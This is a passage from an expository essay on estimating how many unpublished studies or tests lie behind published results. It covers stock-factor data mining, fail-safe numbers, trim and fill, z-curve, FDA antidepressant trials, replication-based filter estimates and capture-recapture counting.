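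Estimates about the published factors were much firmer. With 95% confidence, at most 22% of the factors were false, and luck and selection had inflated their t-statistics by at most 28%. These estimates depend mainly on large t-statistics, which are well represented in journals. A later model by Harvey and Liu, based on 156 published anomalies and 18,113 data-mined strategies, suggested a larger correction. According to LeCompte's *Modeling the Level of Snooping Bias in Asset Pricing Factors*, it implies cutting average published returns by about a third. Chen objects that nobody has shown this method recovers true effects. The estimates of inflation still differ much less than the estimates of how many tests produced the results.

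The claim that most findings are false has a separate problem, which *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (Chen, 2021) traces to the definition of a false discovery. Harvey and colleagues counted 158 of 296 significant published factors as false discoveries because they failed the Bonferroni test. But a factor can fail such a strict test and still have a real effect. Chen simulated their preferred model and counted a factor as false only if its true return was zero. By that definition, 9% of the factors with t-statistics above 2 were false. This is consistent with the 44%, which covers every factor tried, because most of the false ones were never published.

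Chen also made a simple estimate without their model. When a computer generates strategies from accounting data without any theory, researchers know how many it tried. Of 29,000 such strategies, 33% had t-statistics beyond 2. Luck alone would produce about 5%, so at most 5/33, or 15%, of the significant ones are false. A refinement that also uses the smallest t-statistics lowers this limit to 9%. Applying these limits to published factors assumes that researchers with theories find real effects at least as often as the computer does. The limits are looser for strategies that invest in proportion to company size, which gives tiny firms less weight. For the plain returns of those strategies, the refined limit is 41%.

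Repeating the published tests on the same data would not reveal the number of failures. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that researchers can reproduce nearly all the published results, with t-statistics close to the originals. This is good evidence against coding errors and fraud. But a factor that looked good by luck in data from 1970 to 1995 will look equally good when somebody else analyses the same data.

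### How much searching would luck have needed?

*P-hacking* means running tests until one comes out significant and then reporting that one. In *The Limits of p‐Hacking* (2021), Chen supposes that all of the 300 or so published factors came about in this way and that none has a real effect. Chen calculates that this would have required so many tests that 10,000 researchers, each producing eight factors every day, would need hundreds of years to run them.

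This answer is so large because of the largest t-statistics, and k/p gives a rough version of it. A factor with no real effect has a t-statistic beyond 6 about twice in a billion tests, yet dozens of published factors exceed 6. Finding even two dozen by chance would require about 12 billion tests. If 10,000 researchers each ran eight tests a day, they would run about 29 million a year, so the search would take roughly 400 years. The hypothesis that every factor is noise fixes p, so p is not in doubt here.

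An earlier version of the argument gave a far larger number. Chen (2019), in *The Limits of p-Hacking*, used a model in which the probability of publication rises in steps with the t-statistic, and chose the steps to reproduce the published distribution. This guaranteed a very good fit, but the model needed about 100 trillion unpublished factors for every published one. At one factor per minute, 10,000 economists working eight hours a day would have taken 15 million years to test them all. This version also attributed t-statistics above 8 to luck, and pure noise produces those roughly once in a quadrillion tests. The two figures differ enormously because the number of tests needed depends so heavily on how extreme the t-statistics attributed to luck are. Either figure is large enough to rule out luck as the only explanation.

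The 2021 article looks beyond the largest t-statistics, which might be special cases, and considers whether p-hacking could explain the roughly 100 published t-statistics above 4. For those to be luck, journals would need an implausibly abrupt preference for large t-statistics, or researchers would have had to search even more.

These enormous numbers apply only if every factor is noise, so they don't estimate how many factors researchers actually tested. Modest real effects reduce them drastically. If a factor's true effect gives an average t-statistic of 4, about one test in 44 will exceed 6, compared with one in 500 million for noise. Chen's argument therefore shows that the success rate must have been well above what luck provides, at least for some factors, but it doesn't establish whether researchers tried 700 factors or 5,000.

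The number of trials also depends on what counts as one test. Harvey and colleagues counted factors, but a researcher may try 20 definitions of the same factor and publish the best. If the factor is worthless and the 20 results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. In *False Discovery Iceberg in Finance Research?*, LeCompte describes a 2026 paper by López de Prado and Frank Fabozzi that cites this kind of unreported testing as an objection to recent, more optimistic studies of published factors. Such testing does not make the theory that everything is luck plausible, because independent attempts within a project would count toward the 12 billion like any others. It is a bigger problem when a factor has a real but small effect, because choosing the best of 20 definitions exaggerates the effect, and the published t-statistic then looks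 the same as one from a stronger factor tested only once.

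## How many studies are missing from a published literature?

Chen could rule out luck as the whole explanation of published stock factors because some of their t-statistics were enormous. Reviewers in medicine or psychology usually have less evidence. They may have a dozen studies of one question, several of them barely significant, and want to know how many other studies went unpublished. These unpublished studies are called the *file drawer*. Here each study is a trial, and each statistically significant result is a success.

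Journals mostly publish studies that reject the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Lakens, in *Bias detection*, cites two surveys in which 97% and 94% of published studies did so. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, whose 1979 article made the problem of unpublished studies famous, later described the worst case, in which no effect in the field is real and journals publish only the 5% of studies that reach significance by chance. There would then be 19 unpublished studies for every published one.

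### How many null studies would overturn the result?

Rosenthal's remedy was the *fail-safe number*, which applies to a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of several studies of the same question. One simple way to combine k results is to express each as a Z score, the number of standard errors by which it differs from zero, then add the scores and divide by √k. If there is no effect, the combined score has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645.

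Rosenthal asked how many unpublished studies with an average score of zero would drag the combined score down to 1.645. X such studies add nothing to the sum but raise the divisor to √(k + X), so

X = (Z₁ + … + Z_k)² / 1.645² − k.

The fail-safe N is the number of hidden null studies that would overturn the result, not an estimate of how many exist. The reader has to judge whether that many could be hidden, and Rosenthal suggested treating any number above 5k + 10 as implausible, where k is the number of studies found. In 1978 he and Donald Rubin had applied the method to 345 studies of how people's expectations affect others. They calculated a fail-safe N of 65,122 and thought it unlikely that file drawers held so many studies.

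The formula assumes that the scores of unpublished studies average zero. Scargle (1999), in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, points out that this contradicts the idea of a file drawer. If there is no effect, the scores of all studies average zero, so once journals have published the highest 5%, the rest must average less than zero, about −0.11.

Scargle imagines 1,000 studies of a non-existent effect, of which journals publish the 50 with the highest scores. Those 50 average 2.06, and their combined p-value is about 10^−48. The fail-safe number is about 3,900, which looks very reassuring, but the 950 unpublished studies are enough to cancel the effect completely. The fail-safe number is too high because it assumes that unpublished studies average zero, and these average slightly less. About 570 of them would bring the combined score down to 1.645, the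 threshold for significance. A corrected formula that Satish Iyengar and Joel Greenhouse published in 1988 gives this figure, as 11.4 unpublished studies per published one. Scargle calls 11.4 an underestimate because the true ratio is 19, but the formula calculates how many unpublished studies would cancel the significance, not how many exist.

Rosenthal's cutoff does not help here. For 50 published studies it is 260, so applying it would mean dismissing 950 filed studies as implausible, although his own worst case always requires 19 filed studies per published one. The fail-safe number is not a guide to the number of filed studies either, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of published studies, whereas the number of filed studies grows in proportion to it. For five published flukes, the fail-safe number is 34 and there are about 95 filed studies. For 345 flukes with the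 same average score, the fail-safe number is about 187,000 and there are 6,555 filed studies.

Schonemann and Scargle (2008), in *A Generalized Publication Bias Model*, describe how long this objection took to get published. Richard Darlington submitted it to *Psychological Bulletin* in 1980, noting that 345 flukes at a 5% rate imply only 6,900 studies in total. The journal rejected his paper, and in 1988 it rejected a similar one by Hoben Thomas after three years of review. Iyengar and Greenhouse published the point that year. Schonemann and Scargle present these events as an example of publication bias.

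Schonemann and Scargle also consider the case where journals publish every significant study and a fraction r of the others. If p is the success rate, the share of all studies that stay unpublished is (1 − p)(1 − r). With a success rate of 5%, there are 15.8 unpublished studies per published one if r is 1%, and 5.9 if r is 10%. They conclude that a modest number of unpublished studies could account for a literature made up entirely of false positives. But if r is 10%, journals would print nearly two non-significant studies for every significant one, and readers would notice. If every significant result were a false positive, 95% of published studies could be significant only if there were about 18 unpublished studies for each published one.

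### Lead and children's IQ

Eberly and Casella (1999), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Number of Unseen Studies in a Meta-Analysis*, applied three methods to the same 12 studies of whether lead exposure lowers children's IQ. Seven of the studies measured lead in blood and five in teeth. Six of the blood studies and two of the tooth studies found a significant harmful effect.

The fail-safe number is 66 for blood, above Rosenthal's cutoff of 45, and 16 for teeth, below his cutoff of 35. By his rule, only the blood result is safe.

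The second method, which Leon Gleser and Ingram Olkin published in 1996, does estimate how many studies exist. It assumes that lead has no effect. If so, the p-values of all N studies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the m-th smallest should be about m/N. The method also assumes that the m smallest p-values all reached print, with any other published studies a random sample of the rest. The estimate is then

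N = (m − 1) / p₍ₘ₎,

where p₍ₘ₎ is the m-th smallest p-value. Subtracting 1 from m makes the estimate right on average if m is fixed in advance. Eberly and Casella chose m by looking for a bend in a plot of the p-values, which removes that guarantee. For blood, m is 6 and the sixth smallest p-value is 0.05, so the estimate is 5/0.05 = 100 studies. For teeth it is 3/0.12 = 25.

Eberly and Casella's own method does not assume that lead is harmless. It assumes that journals publish every significant study and a fraction r of the others, so a study's overall chance of publication is

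q = p + r(1 − p).

Given q, the number of studies it takes to produce k published ones follows a negative binomial distribution:

P(N = n) = [(n − 1)! / ((k − 1)!(n − k)!)] q^k (1 − q)^(n − k).

Its average is k/q, which is the earlier k/p estimate with the probability of publication in place of the probability of success. Because q is unknown, Eberly and Casella gave it a prior and used simulation to average over its possible values. They had to choose r themselves, so they tried three values, each with three different priors.

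| | Seven blood-lead studies | Five tooth-lead studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe number (unpublished studies needed) | 66 | 16 |
| Gleser and Olkin's total | 100 | 25 |
| Eberly and Casella's expected total, r = 0.9 | 7.1 to 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Eberly and Casella's expected total, r = 0.5 | 8.0 to 9.0 | 7.4 to 8.0 |
| Eberly and Casella's expected total, r = 0.1 | 9.2 to 10.9 | 9.5 to 12.7 |

The first two rows differ so much from the rest because they measure different things. The fail-safe number would be 66 even if every study had been published. The 100 is roughly how many studies it would take to get six p-values of 0.05 or less if lead had no effect on IQ. If lead does lower IQ, we would expect small p-values, and they are not evidence of unpublished studies.

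Eberly and Casella's totals are probably too low when r is small. They took the success rate from the published studies (6/7 for blood), but they also assumed that the filter removes only non-significant studies, which makes successes more common in print than among all studies. If r is 0.1, the one non-significant blood study in print suggests that about ten were done, for a total of 16 studies. The three non-significant tooth studies suggest about 30, for a total of 32. These figures are very rough because they rest on one and three studies, but they are well above the 11 and 13 at the top of the ranges in the table. When r is 0.9, the correction makes almost no difference.

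The lower limits that Eberly and Casella report for Gleser and Olkin's method, 8 studies for blood and 7 for teeth, also seem to be wrong. If only eight blood studies existed and lead had no effect, the chance of six p-values of 0.05 or less would be about 4 in 10 million. The printed formula appears to have a fraction upside down. If we rule out every total that gives p-values this small less than a 2.5% chance, the lower limits are 46 for blood and 11 for teeth.

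Eberly and Casella found the three methods together reassuring, partly because those lower limits were close to their own. That agreement disappears with the corrected limits, but there is still a good argument for their conclusion about blood lead, because there would probably have to be dozens of hidden studies if lead were harmless. The original reviewers, Herbert Needleman and Constantine Gatsonis, thought that even a few negative studies were unlikely to have escaped notice, because the research was expensive and attracted attention. The argument is weaker for tooth lead, where as few as six hidden studies would be enough.

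### Looking for a gap in the funnel

Another approach is the *funnel plot*, which graphs each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large studies cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel is empty.

Duval and Tweedie (2000), in *Trim and Fill*, turn this picture into an estimate. They rank the n studies by distance from the centre of the funnel, with the farthest ranked n, and assume that any missing studies are the ones with the most extreme results on the unfavourable side, say the left. Their first estimator, R₀, counts how many of the farthest studies lie to the right before one on the left turns up, and subtracts 1, because even a complete funnel has on average one such study by luck. The second is

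L₀ = [4T − n(n + 1)] / (2n − 1),

where T is the sum of the ranks of the studies on the right. In a complete funnel T averages n(n + 1)/4, which makes L₀ zero on average.

Suppose there are ten studies and those on the right have ranks 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The four farthest are all on the right, so R₀ is 3. T is 42, so L₀ is 58/19, or about 3 as well.

The centre is unknown in practice, so Duval and Tweedie start from the ordinary meta-analytic average. They estimate how many studies are missing, trim that many studies from the right, and recalculate the centre, repeating these steps until the estimate stops changing. They then put the trimmed studies back, add a mirror image of each on the left, and compute a new average.

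In 19 experiments, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to make intellectual progress. For these experiments, R₀ gave an estimate of 2 missing studies and L₀ gave 3, with standard errors of 2.4 and 2.9. Versions of Gleser and Olkin's method gave 0, 59 or 82. Adding three studies to stand in for the missing ones cut the estimated effect on the pupils' IQ from 0.089 standard deviations to 0.027. The estimators agreed less well on 13 trials of malaria drugs, where R₀ gave 0, L₀ gave 6, and a third estimator, which tends to overestimate, gave 12.

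The trim and fill estimate depends heavily on the assumption about which studies are missing. If journals rejected null results on both sides equally, the funnel would lose studies from its middle but stay symmetric, and trim and fill would find little or nothing missing. A funnel can also be lopsided even when no studies are missing, because researchers who expect a small effect may plan a larger study. Duval and Tweedie recommend the method mainly for checking how much a conclusion might change if studies were missing, and say they are not interested in the exact values it fills in.

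The number of missing studies is harder to estimate in small literatures. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Bayesian Copas Selection Model for Quantifying and Correcting Publication Bias*, cite a survey of 14,886 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews, over 90% of which included fewer than ten studies. In Duval and Tweedie's simulations with 25 studies, ten of them hidden, the estimator R₀ averaged 6.4 missing studies and L₀ averaged 4.6.

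### Passive smoking

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies sued, arguing among other things that publication bias could explain the association. Givens, Smith and Tweedie (1997), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, tried to measure that bias in 35 studies of non-smoking women whose husbands smoked. They disclosed that part of the work drew on advice to tobacco companies and on research the companies had partly funded.

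Their method divides p-values into five ranges and gives each range its own probability of publication. Within a range, the number of missing studies follows a negative binomial distribution, as in Eberly and Casella's model. A computer repeatedly simulates a possible set of missing studies and their results, adds them to the published ones, and recalculates both the risk and the publication probabilities. This produces a range of plausible sets of missing studies and a corrected estimate of the risk.

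On average the model added about 22 studies. Around ten of them suggested a weak harmful effect, and a similar number suggested no harm or a benefit. The estimated relative risk of lung cancer fell from 1.22 to 1.14, cutting the excess risk by about a third. For the 14 American studies, the model added 4.5 studies and the relative risk fell from 1.17 to 1.10. Givens and colleagues pointed out that other researchers had found five unpublished negative studies that the agency's report had not cited.

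That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the estimated number of missing studies depends heavily on the prior. In one test, Givens and colleagues simulated 50 studies and hid none, but the model still estimated that 15.7 were missing, close to the 16.6 implied by the prior alone. In another test they hid 31 studies, and the estimate was about 24. It rose to 30 when they centred the prior on the true rate of suppression. The estimated risk was more stable. When no studies were hidden, for example, it was 0.99, compared with a true value of 1.

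The statisticians who commented on the paper focused on these assumptions. Colin Begg explained that the data can do little to correct the prior because a real effect and a filter that removes large p-values both leave many small ones. The two can be distinguished only through the model's detailed assumptions. Annette Dobson and Keith Dear objected that the prior for the smoking data assumed that journals suppressed unfavourable results. In reply, Givens and colleagues reran the analysis with the same prior for every range of p-values. The relative risk was then 1.19, which reduced the excess risk by about 14% rather than a third. When they also required that less significant studies never be more likely to appear, the relative risk was 1.15. Most of the correction therefore depends on believing in advance that the filter favours significant results. That belief is reasonable, but these 35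 studies provide little independent support for it.

William DuMouchel and Jeffrey Harris suggested that the filter might also depend on a study's size, since a large and expensive study is hard to leave unpublished. Dobson and Dear showed why size matters with a meta-analysis of three small studies. Adding a fourth small study with a one-sided p-value of 0.16 barely changes the average, but adding a large study with the same p-value cuts it nearly in half. A correct count of missing studies would therefore not show how much their absence biases the average.

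The Copas selection model, which Bai and colleagues develop further, lets publication depend on both size and result. Each study gets a publication score

z = γ₀ + γ₁/s + δ,

where s is the study's standard error and δ is random, and the study appears only if z is above zero. A separate parameter, ρ, measures how strongly δ is correlated with the error in the study's result. If ρ is zero, a great many small studies could be missing without biasing the average at all.

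### Working back from the visible results

When a literature contains hundreds or thousands of results, the shape of their distribution can provide information about the missing ones, as it did for stock factors. In brain imaging, a simple case, researchers compare brain activity under two conditions and report the locations where it differs significantly. Comparisons with no such locations usually go unreported, and the BrainMap database does not record them.

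Samartsidis, Montagna and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the prevalence of missing experiments in a neuroimaging meta-analysis*, worked with 16,285 comparisons from 3,492 papers, each of which reported at least one location. They assumed that the number of locations follows a known type of distribution with the zeros cut off. If π(n) is the full distribution, the visible one is

π(n) / (1 − π(0)), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

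Fitting this model to the visible counts gives an estimate of π(0), and the number of missing comparisons per 100 reported is 100 × π(0)/(1 − π(0)). The resulting estimate was at least 6 missing comparisons per 100 reported.

The estimate depends on the distribution assumed for the number of significant locations per comparison. If the average is eight, a Poisson distribution implies that about 0.03 comparisons are missing per 100, while a negative binomial with a typical amount of extra spread implies 12.5. Samartsidis and colleagues could reject the Poisson because it fitted the visible counts very badly, but two distributions that both fit well can still imply different numbers of comparisons with no significant locations. Their method also assumes that researchers report every comparison with at least one significant location. Finally, a scan covers the whole brain and offers many chances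 for some location to reach significance, so an estimate of 6 null comparisons per 100 does not mean that nearly all the research is published.

Estimates like this can provide a benchmark for the fail-safe number, which otherwise has none. *Assessing robustness against potential publication bias in Activation Likelihood Estimation (ALE) meta-analyses* starts from an estimate of 5 to 30 unpublished null studies per 100 published studies. For a meta-analysis of 38 finger-tapping studies, the upper figure implies about 11 unpublished null studies, so a finding should survive when at least 11 null studies are added.

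*Z-curve* applies the same idea to significance tests. A test's *power* is its probability of reaching significance, given the true effect and the sample size, so it is the success rate of that trial. In *Z-curve 2.0*, Bartoš and Schimmack (2022) convert only the significant results to z-scores and find the mixture of seven groups, with power ranging from 5% to nearly 100%, that best reproduces the distribution of those scores. The shape of the distribution depends on power because low-power tests that reach significance mostly do so narrowly, whereas high-power tests often produce large scores.

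Once the mixture is known, the failures follow from k/p, applied to each group separately. Suppose that 50 of 100 significant results come from tests with 17% power and 50 from tests with 85% power. The first 50 imply about 294 tests and the second 50 about 59, for a total of 353. The *expected discovery rate*, or EDR, is the share of all tests that were significant, here 100/353, or 28%. The file-drawer ratio, the number of non-significant results for each significant one, is

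(1 − EDR) / EDR,

which is about 2.5. These include any non-significant results that did reach print.

Bartoš and Schimmack estimated EDRs of 16% and 14% for two samples of social psychology, in which about 90% of the published results were significant. An EDR of 16% implies about 525 non-significant results for every 100 significant ones, while the journals printed about 11. But the 95% interval for the 16% estimate ran from 5% to 32%, which implies between about 210 and 1,900 non-significant results, and the upper figure is Rosenthal's worst case. For clinical trials, *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) estimated an EDR of 30%, while 69.7% of the results in abstracts were significant. That implies about 190 unreported non-significant results for every 100 significant ones.

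The intervals are wide because the estimate depends most on the tests with the lowest power, which are also the hardest to measure. In the example with 353 tests, if ten of the significant results had come from tests with 5% power instead of 17%, the total would rise to 494. In Bartoš and Schimmack's simulations, the typical error in the EDR was 11.7 percentage points with 100 significant results and still 6.5 points with 1,000. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, so Bartoš and Schimmack widened them by five points on each side. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) also found that the resampling method behind z-curve's intervals can fail to give the stated coverage.

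Other methods do not clearly do better. In simulations of six tools for detecting publication bias, none was consistently best, and all six performed poorly when true effects varied between studies or when few studies were published. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) describes the power of z-curve's competitors as modest, and notes that z-curve can itself be systematically wrong about the EDR in some situations. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) estimates the number of missing studies from a different fitted model, which assumes that non-significant studies are never more likely to be published than significant ones. That estimate can't fall below zero, so its random errors do not cancel out and it may be too high on average.

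### Many analyses in one study

In a 2015 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he would be sceptical of any such estimate, because using the shape of a distribution to infer what is missing is so sensitive to measurement and selection. He also called the file-drawer problem overrated, and nothing compared with the "garden of forking paths", his name for the many choices researchers make in processing and analysing their data, such as whether to drop outliers or look at men and women separately. Even someone who runs a single analysis may have chosen it after seeing the data, and would have chosen another if the data had been different.

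Gelman did not compare the two problems numerically, but a simple calculation shows how choosing among analyses can replace unpublished studies as the source of published flukes. If there are no real effects and each study has one analysis, tested at the 5% significance level, there are on average 19 unpublished studies for each published fluke. If each researcher can pick the best of five independent analyses, 23% of studies will have a significant result, and the number of unpublished studies per fluke falls to 3.4. With 20 analyses, it falls to about 0.6. A field could therefore publish most of its studies and still be full of false results. Alternative analyses of real data usually overlap, so these figures overstate the effect.

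The fail-safe number and trim and fill assume that each study contributes one result, which researchers did not select from a larger set. Z-curve works with tests, so some of the missing results it infers may be unreported analyses of published data rather than unpublished studies. Bartoš and Schimmack note that some questionable research practices produce a cluster of barely significant results, and suggest repeating the calculation with a stricter threshold to see whether the answer changes.

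Begg raised a similar problem about passive smoking. Most of the papers he could check reported on the non-smokers in larger studies of lung cancer. Researchers in such studies routinely collect information on diet, alcohol, smoking and much else, then look through it for interesting correlations. In an unknown number of other lung-cancer studies, researchers had probably asked about husbands who smoked but never published the answers. Anyone estimating how many studies are missing must first decide whether to count all of these or only those in which somebody ran the analysis and was disappointed by the result.

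## How can the filter itself be measured?

Suppose journals have published 50 studies of a question, 45 of them significant. If journals publish every significant study and half of the non-significant ones, about 55 studies were run. If they publish only one in 20 of the non-significant ones, about 145 were run. Another 500 published studies in the same proportions would fit both assumptions equally well. But if someone traced 20 non-significant studies through the people who ran them and found that only one had been published, that result would be about 20,000 times as likely if journals publish one in 20 as if they publish half.

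Measuring a filter takes information like this, which did not pass through it.

### Lists made before the results

Medical researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval before they start, so the committee's files list studies before anyone knows their results. In *Publication bias in clinical research* (1991), Easterbrook, Berlin and colleagues followed up 487 projects that an Oxford committee had approved between 1984 and 1987. By May 1990, the projects' investigators had analysed 285 of them and published 52% of those.

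Eberly and Casella cite the main result, an odds ratio of 3.56 (95% interval 1.82 to 6.99) in favour of significant results being published or presented. The corresponding ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 60% of projects without significant results were published or presented, their odds were 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 3.56 gives odds of 5.3 to 1 for projects with significant results, or a probability of 84%, which is only 1.4 times as high. For publication alone, the odds ratio was 2.32.

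The audit also showed that researchers did more of the filtering than journals did. Of 78 projects that apparently reached neither a journal nor a conference, 43 had null results. Researchers left 26 of those unwritten because the results were null, while journals rejected only eight, so a study of journals' rejection letters would have missed most of the filtering.

A single odds ratio can hide large differences between types of study, though. The odds ratio was 3.79 for observational and laboratory studies, but 0.84 (interval 0.34 to 2.09) for randomised trials. The trials therefore showed no sign of a filter, but there were too few to rule out a moderate one.

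Such audits are slow because researchers need years to publish and auditors must then track them down. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* notes that the Oxford audit lost 25% of its projects to follow-up. If the researchers who could not be reached had more unpublished null results than the rest, the audit underestimated the strength of the filter.

A reviewer also cannot safely apply one committee's publication rate to another. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* pooled 17 audits and found that about 46% of approved studies reached journals, but the audits varied so much that the prediction interval for a new audit ran from 22% to 72%.

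### What the drug regulator saw

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency receives each trial's plan before the trial starts, so it would notice if the company later hid the trial or switched its main outcome. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. A 2022 paper with the same title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs.

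| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article gave a positive impression instead | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative or questionable | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Journals published 51 trials of the older drugs, and 48 of them (94%) appeared positive. The FDA's files contained 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full data did.

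Counting the missing trials correctly would not have been enough to undo this. Suppose an analyst had worked out from the journals that 23 trials were missing and that 22 of them were not positive. With those added back, 49 of the 74 trials, or 66%, would still have looked positive, because 11 published articles presented trials as positive when they were not. The comparison with the FDA's files revealed these misleading articles, which a method that estimates the number of missing studies cannot detect.

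Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials of the newer drugs, up from 11% for the older drugs (four of 37, by the update's count). The improvement is encouraging, but it rests on 15 trials, and companies do not decide about each trial independently. Five of the six unpublished trials were of vilazodone. The sixth was of desvenlafaxine, as were the two trials with misleading articles. The other two drugs, both approved in 2013, showed no reporting bias.

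The FDA's list is also filtered. The comparison used approval packages, so it covered only approved drugs. If a company gave up on a drug after a run of failed trials, those trials would not be in the 74 or the 30.

### Registered trials without results

Public registries apply the same idea more widely. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the rule.

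Other counts differ. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* cites an academic-run tracker's estimate that around 20% of sponsors have not published results, and an analysis in which 59% of trials missed the legal deadline. Counts also depend heavily on how long after completion the trials are checked. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 58% of 1,091 trials had reported results in some form within two years of completion, and 81% within five.

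Sponsors have had little reason to fear penalties for reporting trial results late. According to the Good Men Project article, the FDA had sent only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2017 and had never fined anyone. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent further letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October 2026.

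A registry shows how many trials there were, but if a sponsor posts nothing, the result remains unknown. Suppose a registry lists 100 trials, 70 of which have results, and 40 of those are positive. The success rate among all 100 could be anything from 40%, if every unreported trial failed, to 70%, if every one succeeded. The upper end is unlikely, but counting every unreported trial as a failure would also be a mistake, because companies drop products for commercial reasons and academics change laboratories without writing up their work.

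Registries can be incomplete too, and checking them against an earlier list reveals the gaps. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* examined 347 trials that ethics committees in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved in 2016, and found that 5.8%, about 20 trials, were not on any registry. Researchers stopped 31.1% early, mostly because they could not recruit enough patients, and made no results available for 20.5%.

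### Replications of published experiments

Replicating published studies can reveal part of the filter even when nobody kept a list of the trials. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) starts from a symmetry. Suppose every experiment, published or not, has a replication of the same size. Before any filtering, a significant original with a non-significant replication should be as common as the reverse. Say there are 100 pairs of each kind.

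Now suppose journals print every significant original and one in ten of the others, without regard to the replication. Among published experiments there will be 100 pairs in which only the original was significant, and ten in which only the replication was. The ratio of 100 to 10 recovers the journals' preference for significant results. In general, if w(z) is the probability that journals publish a study with score z, and f(a, b) is how often a published original scores a and its replication scores b, then

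f(b, a) / f(a, b) = w(b) / w(a).

Real replications are often larger than the originals, and Andrews and Kasy extend the method to allow for that.

They applied it to 18 economics experiments from two leading journals. Non-significant results were 0.029 times as likely to be published as significant ones, a preference of about 34 to 1. The standard error was 0.028, so the data are also consistent with a preference as weak as 12 to 1 or far stronger than 34 to 1. For 73 psychology experiments, they estimated a relative publication probability of 0.009 for results not significant at the 10% level, and 0.205 for those significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level.

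These probabilities are relative, so they do not determine N. If journals published half of the significant originals and one in 20 of the others, the example would have 50 pairs with a significant original and five without, instead of 100 and ten. The ratio would be the same, but there would be twice as many experiments for each published one. In the economics data, 16 of the 18 originals were significant. If journals published every significant experiment, the two non-significant originals would imply about 2/0.029 = 69 non-significant experiments, for a total of 85. If journals published only half of the significant experiments, the total would be 170. Relative probabilities are still enough to correct the size of published effects. After the correction, only six of the 18 economics results were still significant.

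The preference of 34 to 1 describes a different filter from the one in the Oxford audit, where significant projects were perhaps 1.4 times as likely to be published. The audit counted a project as published if it appeared in any journal or at a conference. An economics experiment had to appear in one of two leading journals, and the replicators then picked the most important significant finding from each paper. Andrews and Kasy point out that their figure therefore covers both publication and selection for replication.

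The filter can be detected from the asymmetry, but not from the number of failed replications, which can be high even without a filter. If no effect in a field were real and journals published everything, only 2.5% of significant results would be significant again in the same direction. In psychology, 43 of the 73 pairs had a significant original and a non-significant replication, compared with 8 of 18 in economics. Andrews and Kasy estimate that this difference comes mainly from smaller true effects in psychology, not a harsher filter.

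The method assumes that the replications passed through no filter. That is reasonable for large projects that choose their studies in advance and report everything, but not if people publish replications only when they debunk a finding. The method can also fail if researchers run an experiment twice and report whichever version was more significant, because the chance of publication then depends on an unreported result.

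Some failures of this kind would produce inconsistent ratios. If journals publish medium scores five times as often as low ones, and high scores twice as often as medium ones, then pairs that combine a high score with a low one should give a ratio of ten. An earlier version of the paper, Andrews and Kasy (2017), derives this check but in practice compares the model with a more flexible alternative. That comparison showed no sign of failure in the economics data (p = 0.53), though with 18 experiments it would probably have detected only a gross failure.

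Measuring the filter through replication requires a new experiment for every data point. The psychology project made 158 articles available and completed 100 replications, of which 73 suited the method. Andrews and Kasy also have a method that uses only published estimates and their standard errors, and it gave answers similar to those of the replication method for both sets of experiments. It was less stable for studies of minimum wages and employment, where no replications existed. The relative probability of publishing a significant *positive* effect on jobs was estimated at 0.70, 0.23 or 1.17, depending on the model.

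### Two records of the same failures

Suppose a factory has two records of machine failures, an automatic log with 30 entries and a file of staff reports with 24. Twelve failures appear in both. The staff reported 12 of the 30 failures in the log, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all failures, their 24 reports imply a total of

30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

The two records together contain 42 different failures, so about 18 escaped both.

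This is the *capture-recapture* method. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* traces it to the Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen, who used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. It doesn't require a list of all the failures or knowledge of how good either record is, so it takes little work where two records already exist. But it is not very precise with numbers this small. A version with a small-sample correction, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses to count infections, gives an estimate of 59 here, with a 95% interval from about 42 to 75.

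The estimate also depends on matching the entries correctly. If three of the 12 shared failures went unrecognised because staff noted the wrong machine, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two records are independent. If staff tend to report failures they have seen in the log, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. With 18 shared failures instead of 12, the estimate would be 40. If staff tend to leave out failures that are already in the log, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. With six shared failures, it would be 120.

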